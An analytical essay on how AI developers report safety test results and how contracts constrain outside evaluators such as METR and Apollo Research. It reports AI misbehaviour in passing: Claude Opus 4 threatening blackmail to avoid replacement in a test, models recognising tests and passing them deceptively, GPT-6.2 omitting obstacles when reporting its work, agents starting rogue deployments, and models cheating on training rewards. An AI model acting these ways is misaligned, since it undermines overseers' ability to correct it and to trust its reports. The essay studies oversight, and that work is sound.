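While such agreements applied, outsiders could infer very little from an employee's silence, because the employee could have been content or bound by a contract. Dye's model describes the same problem for companies that may have nothing to disclose. Now that those clauses have ended, silence is somewhat more informative, but ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover test results and internal discussions, which a person would need to cite to show that someone had softened a finding. Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures.

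This may partly explain why there is so much testimony about launch dates and so little about wording. Everyone on a team notices a one-week deadline, and an employee can describe it without revealing a secret. Few people see both the evaluators' draft of a system card and the final text. None of the staff quoted here says that a manager or press officer changed a result in a system card, and the practice should not be assumed to be common. But Google's authors and Meta's researchers described that kind of editing in other research, and in both cases it took internal documents to support the claim. Robinson would have been well placed to know whether it happened at OpenAI. On September 10, less than a month before the resignation became public, he was advertising on X for a "safety transparency editor" at the company.

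## What the published safety reports show

Unlike staff testimony, system cards are public, so anyone can compare them with the company's promises and launch posts. But the company produces all of these documents, so comparing them cannot uncover a finding that it left out of every one.

### Missing and late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no system card with it. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this with pledges that Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the White House, companies had promised a report, including tests for dangerous capabilities, on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company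 had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published one.

Readers therefore knew that Google had results, and according to disclosure theory, this is when they should be most suspicious of silence. But Google may just have been slow to write the model card. It came out weeks after the launch, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", as Goldman reported in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025).

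OpenAI gave a different reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a card that April, saying that it was not a "frontier" model and did not require one. The reason was plausible because the White House pledge covered only the most powerful models, but it left OpenAI to decide which of its products qualified. Earlier that year, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its card. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the meantime the public had a "medium" risk label and a promise of a card.

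The Seoul pledge allows a company to hold back details that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company makes that judgment itself. This exception could justify leaving details out of a report, but it could hardly justify publishing no report at all.

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards on launch day. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with that model on November 17. Anthropic dated its Fable 5.1 card September 1, the day Axios reported the launch in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI also published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to two other models. The companies may publish partly out of goodwill, but laws now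 require some of this reporting.

The cards are also much more detailed. The GPT-6 Astra card has more than 20 pages on whether the model behaves as people intend and nearly 30 on whether people can monitor its reasoning, with results from outside testers. There are still gaps. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version.

Reporters writing the first news stories may not have time to use a system card published on launch day, because hardly anyone can read 200 pages in an afternoon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, published his review of the Fable 5.2 card two days after launch and began publishing his review of the GPT-6.2 card four days after that model's launch. Until such reviews appear, most coverage probably relies on the launch post and the company's spokespeople.

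### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded each area, and the institute averaged their scores. These are the overall grades and the grades for the two areas closest to safety reporting.

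| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade covers which dangerous abilities a company tests for, how hard it tries to draw them out, and whether outsiders test the model or review the results. None of the nine companies scored above a C+. The information sharing grade is harder to interpret because a company could report its test results perfectly and still lose marks for its policy positions. The grade's ten indicators include the company's stance on regulation, whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

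The institute also compared reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at all three. This is evidence about commercial messaging in general, but it doesn't show that any particular test result was wrong or distorted.

### Results with and without safeguards

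Testing a model without its safeguards shows how dangerous it could be if someone got around them, while testing it with the safeguards on shows how well they work. In a paper for the research group FAR.AI, Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported only one of these tests. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but not for the safeguarded models. Google reported results only for the safeguarded Gemini 1.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta offered little more than a sentence saying that it had not detected meaningful help to malicious users.

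Bowen and colleagues then tested four models themselves. They measured the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger the safety filters. They also rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
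|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if judged only by their knowledge scores, and o1 looks about as safe as Gemini if judged only by compliance. Readers need both scores to see that GPT-4o combined high knowledge with weak refusals, and that o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini if its refusals failed. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they used the knowledge scores as a substitute for testing such models directly. They also call their limits for acceptable risk (60 percent knowledge and 20 percent compliance) arbitrary.

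Some companies now report both kinds of result. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compares eight release documents and praises Meta's report on its Muse Spark model for reporting both. Meta wrote that the model's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached its high-risk category before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Samadi points out that this conclusion depends on how well Meta tested the safeguards.

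Testing only the finished product can miss a weak layer of protection. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of the model with different safeguards switched off. With all safeguards on, every version refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. But without the filters that surround the model, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

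The same problem can arise when a fix applies to only one product. Anthropic acknowledged in its Fable 5 card that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. It said it had largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions for claude.ai, its own chat service. Another company that builds a chatbot on Fable 5 writes its own instructions, so it may not benefit from the change.

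### How a true report can mislead

Suppose a company reports that its new model refuses 95 percent of dangerous chemistry requests, compared with 90 percent for the old one. Both figures are accurate, but the company has not published the first row of this table. All the numbers are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer correctly without safeguards | 30% | 90% |
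| Dangerous requests it refuses | 90% | 95% |
| Dangerous requests that get a correct answer | 3% | 4.5% |

The last row assumes that a model refuses hard and easy requests equally often. The old model complies with 10 percent of dangerous requests and answers 30 percent of those correctly, so 3 percent of all requests get a correct answer. The new model complies with 5 percent and answers 90 percent of those correctly, which raises the share by half, to 4.5 percent. For someone who has found a way around the refusals, the share of correct answers triples from 30 to 90 percent.

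The company may also have changed the test. If it made the requests blunter, both models would recognise them as dangerous more easily. The old model might then refuse 97 percent of the new requests, in which case the apparent improvement from 90 to 95 percent would be a decline from 97 to 95. Readers could discover this only if the company ran the old model on the new test.

On September 22, 2026, OpenAI noted in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions. Readers can therefore compare later models with Astra on the same tests.

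A result is also hard to interpret without a baseline to compare it with. A refusal rate of 95 percent would be impressive if competing models refused 80 percent of the same requests, but worrying if they refused 99 percent. Even when a report includes a comparison, the models may not have been tested in the same way. Samadi notes that some scores for other companies' models in Google's documents on Gemini 3 Pro came from those companies, not from Google's own tests. Those companies may have put more or less effort than Google into drawing out what their models could do.

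Readers also need to know which score would have changed the company's decision. In a biology exercise for the Fable 5.2 card, small teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario using Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic kept its limit fixed or moved it as the scores rose.

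### Tests that a dangerous model would pass

A good test result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would get the same one. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive and that honest models pass a test 95 percent of the time. If deceptive models pass 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If deceptive models can recognise the test and behave well during it, they might pass 90 percent of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 9.5 percent.

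Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 repeatedly during training and used the results to improve the model. The system card it published in May 2025 therefore faced the objection that when developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, a pass doesn't show whether they removed the underlying problem or only taught the model to handle those tests. A deceptive model that detected the tests could also get much the same report as an honest one.

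Members of the team that wrote the assessment replied that they had not trained hard against it. They had also examined earlier versions of the model, and they thought a deceptive model would probably have made a mistake at some point. They had not meant the assessment to prove that the model was safe to release. They thought it was safe mainly because it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They acknowledged that much of what had persuaded them came from informal probing too extensive to document, so even a 120-page card can leave out some of the evidence that most convinced the team.

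OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, while performing about as well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that such tests become more misleading over time, so an unchanged score means that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI may not be losing ground, but if a model recognises tests more often, the same score is weaker evidence that it will behave well in ordinary use.

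### Launch posts beside the results

Softening should be easiest to see in launch posts, because the company has published the full result elsewhere. The table compares claims from recent launches with what the companies reported in their safety documents or alongside the claim. "Omitted" means the claim leaves out a relevant finding.

| Claim at launch | Reported result | Classification |
|---|---|---|
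| Fable 5: misaligned behaviour is low and similar to Opus 4.8's | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Matching |
| Fable 5.2: "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" make general release possible | The underlying model saved teams more time in a biology exercise than Opus 5.5 did | Softened |
| GPT-6 Astra: "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | It stayed within its authorised target more often than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol | Softened |
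| GPT-6.2: "Professional outputs that match industry standards" | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work | Omitted |

The Fable 5 claim is a nearly ideal example of how to do this. Anthropic named the earlier model it was comparing with, defined misaligned behaviour, and directed readers to the section of the card with the full result. It did not mention that Mythos Preview had done slightly better, but including this would have changed few readers' conclusions.

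The Fable 5.2 sentence is only mildly softened. Anthropic tells readers that the model could be misused and that the safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. But the sentence uses the word "strong" without giving a measurement, and it omits that the ability the safeguards are meant to restrict has grown.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, first calls the model the most aligned in the world and later calls it "our most aligned model", which is a much smaller claim. Sam Altman also made the smaller claim in an interview, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. As evidence, the post cites a test in which OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. This supports a claim that Astra improves on Sol, but the test included no other company's model.

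Even the comparison between the two OpenAI models is hard to interpret. The post specifies that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without production safeguards, but the same sentence does not specify whether Astra did or how many attempts were made. With 50 attempts, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent.

The line about GPT-6.2 is a heading in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, not a safety claim. Still, a business that relies on the model's work would want to know that the model more often leaves out problems it encountered. The post covers safety under a separate heading, the sixth of seven, so the classification applies only to the sales claim. OpenAI did include the finding among the main points at the start of the system card, where it also disclosed that the new models were at first easier to trick into breaking their rules.

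Four claims are too few to show how often companies soften their findings, and someone else might classify two of them differently. But they do show that a company can publish a frank card and a boastful launch post on the same day.

Sales language that doesn't help readers judge the risks can also get into the card itself. When OpenAI added an appendix on its personal agents, called dots, to the GPT-6 Astra card, it described them in the change log as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything".

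Companies also let product managers speak about safety. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its head of product management for research and labs described the model's safety testing to a reporter, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A drug company with a strict firewall would normally want its medical staff to answer questions about safety testing.

### Dangerous abilities as a selling point

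OpenAI listed a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, among GPT-6 Astra's achievements in the launch post. In the safety overview it published the same day, it presented the model's hacking ability as the most important safety concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced the Critical rating two days before the launch. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the rating and the slogan in the same article. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

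Critics have made the same complaint about Anthropic's Mythos models. In early April 2026, the company gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. On June 9, it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes months of headlines that "teased" a model with extraordinary abilities. *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, from the news digest Improve the News, gives the cynical view that Anthropic spent two months warning that Mythos was too dangerous to release and then sold it to the public.

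Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the critics some support. Anthropic wrote that someone could misuse Fable 5 to "cause serious damage" if it had no safeguards. In the next paragraph, it said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Both statements give a security company choosing a supplier a reason to buy.

But the danger was real. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and web browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security, which a company that only wanted publicity would not have wanted. The critics' summary also omits the safeguards, which passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted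 making these safeguards overcautious so it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

The blackmail finding of May 2025 is much harder to explain as advertising. In a test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave the model access to the emails of an invented company, which showed that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. When prompted to consider the long-term consequences, the model frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer shut it down. The testers had designed the scenario to make the model choose between accepting its replacement and manipulating someone, so the result does not show how often it would try blackmail in ordinary use. Many headlines said only that the model had "resorted to blackmail".

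The story made the model sound clever, but few businesses want an assistant that blackmails people to have access to their email. Goldman reports that Anthropic also faced a backlash over another result in the same card, in which the model reported its users to the authorities, and that some people said such findings made them distrust both the model and the company. Anthropic explained that being open about its own standards would push competitors to improve theirs. That explanation is flattering to the company, but the backlash suggests that publishing the results did hurt its reputation.

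Goldman thinks other companies will probably reveal less about their own models to avoid a similar backlash, but argues that hiding test results would create mistrust and make risks harder to address. In the spring of 2025, Google and OpenAI were criticized for late or missing safety reports, while Anthropic published a 120-page report and got the most alarming headlines. Companies have little to gain from publishing their findings if readers dismiss all the alarming ones as publicity stunts and all the reassuring ones as attempts to hide problems.

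Readers can criticise exaggeration without penalising companies for disclosing problems, for instance by checking whether a company explains how artificial a test was. They can also credit companies for reporting findings that don't help sell the product, such as GPT-6.2's tendency to leave out obstacles and Fable 5's weaker answers about suicide.

### Motive

Documents can show that a company softened a sentence, but they rarely show why. The writer who called GPT-6 Astra the world's most aligned model may have wanted to hide a weakness, or may have believed the claim after months of working on the model. Google may have published its card late because it decided to launch first and explain later, or because of an ordinary backlog, which probably explains many late clinical trial results. A researcher who worked on the Opus 4 assessment said publicly that the aim was to let readers decide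 whether to be nervous, not to reassure them. That may well be true of the researchers, but it doesn't explain why managers approved publication.

A judgement can also change for reasons that readers cannot check. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the change, but readers cannot tell whether anyone there argued for a higher rating, or favoured "low" because it would still sound reassuring in a headline.

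To answer such questions, outsiders would need the evaluators' first draft, the comments on it, and the dates on which product and communications staff saw it. Drafts of this kind showed what Google's researchers had changed in their paper on recommendation software. OpenAI's public change logs list some of the changes it makes after publication, but not its earlier edits.

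## What outside evaluators saw and were allowed to publish

The contract that lets an outside evaluator see a company's test records and unreleased models also limits what the evaluator can tell the public.

Before work starts, the company and the evaluator have to agree on which versions of the model the evaluator can test, which documents it can read and which employees it can question. They also have to agree on how long the work will last, who pays for it, who approves the report, what the company can redact, and whether the evaluator can tell readers about the redactions. If readers don't know that a passage is missing, they will treat the report as complete.

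Evaluators with more access tend to face tighter limits on publication, since they could reveal company secrets. They can avoid these limits by testing a model without the company's help, but this is seldom possible before a release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which came from partnerships with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts free access to models.

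### From GPT-5 to the spring of 2026

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and the answers made METR more confident in its measurements.

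OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication, which METR disclosed in a "note on independence". Sato, a METR employee, later listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had given OpenAI six days before the launch. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone, and that the review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

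Sato may well be right about the conclusions. But METR trusted its own results partly because of the checklist, and readers could not see exactly what METR had asked or how OpenAI had answered.

OpenAI has even more control over how its own documents present outside work. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said it had the final say on the text of its system cards. It also said it had given outside testers of o3 both early versions and the final launch candidates, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI tested early versions of its models and released later ones.

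METR negotiated better terms for a project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In February and March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that agents plausibly could start one on a small scale, but could not make it very hard to stop.

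The four companies named in the report could approve or refuse the release of each piece of non-public information about them, but METR did not need their permission to publish the report itself, even if its conclusions were unwelcome. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

However, a company could leave the project at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell the public. If METR had started with five companies and the one with the worst results had left, the published report would have covered the other four, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that a fifth had taken part. Nobody has suggested that this happened, but the right to leave silently gives a company some bargaining power even if it never uses it.

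METR noted redactions in the report only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

METR also held back some criticism without being asked. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

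A reader commenting on the report took this to mean that METR had dropped criticism to protect its relationships. But METR's explanation was also that it could not defend the criticism, and an evaluator should drop claims it cannot defend. If METR let flattering claims through on equally weak evidence, however, its report would favour the companies even though it contained no false statement.

METR called not needing company approval a meaningful improvement, but its next report on an OpenAI model did need approval. In June 2026, METR (2026) said in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI had given it a version of the model without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to questions from the earlier project. A communications department's approval is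 harder to justify than a lawyer's, because its job is to protect the company's reputation and it has no special knowledge of trade secrets or security.

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models are acceptably safe, and METR looks for weaknesses in the argument. METR's criticism can then appear beside Anthropic's account, an arrangement that helped readers in one of Cain and colleagues' experiments. But Anthropic still chooses how to frame the question. It told Reuters that evaluators it has previously worked with decide their own methods, findings and publications.

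Reviewers who rely on public documents have the most freedom but the least material to examine. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft near the end. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

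Google DeepMind had argued that a model could cause severe harm only if it had at least a basic awareness of its own situation and could avoid detection as skillfully as the best humans. Barrett and colleagues found counterexamples to the second requirement, such as the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, even though nobody had hidden anything. They also thought the test results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

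The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had published it only as research. They had to write their own definition of severe harm, and they spent much of their time reconstructing analyses that the company might already have had. A reviewer with access could have settled some of these points by asking, but these reviewers could publish their criticism without a communications team's approval.

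### The pledges of September 2026

By then METR had tried working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee worked at Anthropic for three weeks. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six after OpenAI agreed to more visits. They still could not question the model involved or look directly at some of the relevant data.

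In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to go much further by giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. He also wrote that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

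Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarises it, this promise is weaker than either chief executive's, because a company could keep it by letting an outside laboratory test a finished model for a week.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's evaluators are to attack Anthropic's newest models, test its safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. It said money from a shared fund or a government would be better, but neither existed yet.

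Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even without the fee. It also has a reason to want to know about faults in a product it relies on. Anthropic chose and paid its own inspector, as Gujarat's polluting plants used to do. Its defence is reasonable up to a point, since somebody has to pay and few nonprofits could supply staff on this scale.

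### The dispute over publication

The contracts still had to be written after the pledges. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar an evaluator at one company from working inside another at the same time.

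Another source, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training might explain both why the model is good at programming and why it cheats.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that, according to sources, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least October 5, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that it kept a right to review and sign off reports only from new firms, while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole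 reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

Anthropic's distinction is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm might misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct the mistake by commenting on a draft, without the power to refuse publication. If Accenture, the evaluator that Anthropic pays, counts as a new firm, it also needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

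Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that the team would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

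The update's independence standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. Accenture is a harder case because it receives money from Anthropic and uses Anthropic's product throughout its own business.

In November METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. The report raised concern that leading companies were close to building AI that could create its successors by itself, and some people called for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's terms with Anthropic evidently did not stop it from publishing a finding that created political trouble for the company. This is an imperfect test, though, because investors could read the same finding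 as proof that Anthropic was ahead.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works, a field called interpretability. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and METR had already tested many of OpenAI's models.

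| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with a list of employees they can talk to freely |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run, within agreed access and resources |
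| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |

This is much more than outsiders had before. If all six of Apollo's staff work full time, they will put in a total of about 24 months of work, compared with less than one month for METR's first visit to Anthropic. METR can choose what to investigate within its training run. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

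The evaluators' access is also less than Altman promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Von Arx said evaluators need to talk to staff because "they tell you what you're missing".

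OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Companies have good reasons to keep outsiders off Slack, where safety discussions are mixed with personal matters and business plans. But those reasons do not justify withholding every message, because a company can hand over a selection on a subject or let evaluators search certain channels under supervision.

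In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has retreated from a stronger commitment. He notes that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. His reading of the announcement is fair, though OpenAI called this a first phase, and Transluce expects a follow-up with broader access in early 2027.

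Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its job is to help the company fix problems. Such work may make models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent reporting, because the evaluator's main reader is the company it evaluates.

Apollo Research accepted less than it had recently called for. In late September, it argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Seven weeks later, it accepted a pilot with "scoped rules of access". A limited pilot may be the only way to get a better agreement later,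 but a company that knows this can keep offering limited pilots.

### Apollo's terms clause by clause

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes "meta-transparency", the right to explain the limits on its work, as an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms on publication.

Apollo will publish two reports. The first covers whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control. The second covers whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened when employees use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Each will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions that Apollo could not assess. Apollo announced the reports in advance, so readers will notice if one does not appear. This protects against suppression in the same way as registering a clinical trial.

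OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Some redaction is reasonable, since evidence about training could show competitors how OpenAI builds its models. But the word "simply" weakens the restriction, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, and OpenAI could nearly always cite confidentiality as a second reason for removing something embarrassing.

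Apollo is allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, it can write that it has seen strong evidence it cannot show, or that readers can no longer check a conclusion. The clause allowing this is more useful than the ban on removing unfavourable findings, because Apollo can use it without proving OpenAI's motive.

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the contract calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. A company has a legitimate interest in this restriction because an employee may be mistaken, out of date or joking, and readers might take a casual remark for an official statement. Readers can also rely more on formal confirmation than on a conversation.

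But the clause applies to the kind of evidence that is hardest to get any other way. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a manager shortened a test to meet a launch date. There may be no document to support this, and OpenAI would have to confirm an accusation against itself. If it declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

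Another rule makes such conversations less likely. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This lets the company stop accidental leaks and keep track of what outsiders know. But an employee with a complaint about managers might not want them to know, especially after OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators even without such a rule.

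### Telling secrecy from reputation

Companies have sound reasons to hide a method of making a weapon, a weakness attackers could use, or a training technique that cost millions of dollars to develop. They also have an interest in hiding findings that make them look bad. Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate concerns. They think evaluators should keep editorial control and developers should have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information.

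One way to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the company's reputation is to ask whether the company would remove the same kind of detail from a favourable finding. OpenAI publicly reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one test. If a company can publish a failure rate of zero, the rate is not a trade secret, and redacting a rate of 20 percent on the same test would mainly protect the company's reputation.

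A hypothetical case shows how the different terms would work. An evaluator learns that an unreleased model gave false accounts of its work in 30 of 1,000 internal tasks. The evaluator also learns from records that the problem began when engineers added a particular set of training exercises, and from an employee that managers had known about it for a month. The exercises could be a trade secret, but the failure rate would be of little use to a competitor, and the managers' delay would be of no use.

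| Terms | What the company could keep out | What readers would know about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole text, as for GPT-5.6 Sol | Any of the three facts | That the company approved the text |
| Approval of each non-public fact, as in the Frontier Risk Report | Any of the three facts, but not METR's overall conclusion | Only the redactions METR considered highly relevant, and nothing if the company left |
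| Apollo's redaction clause | The training exercises, and perhaps the rate | How the redaction affected the conclusions |
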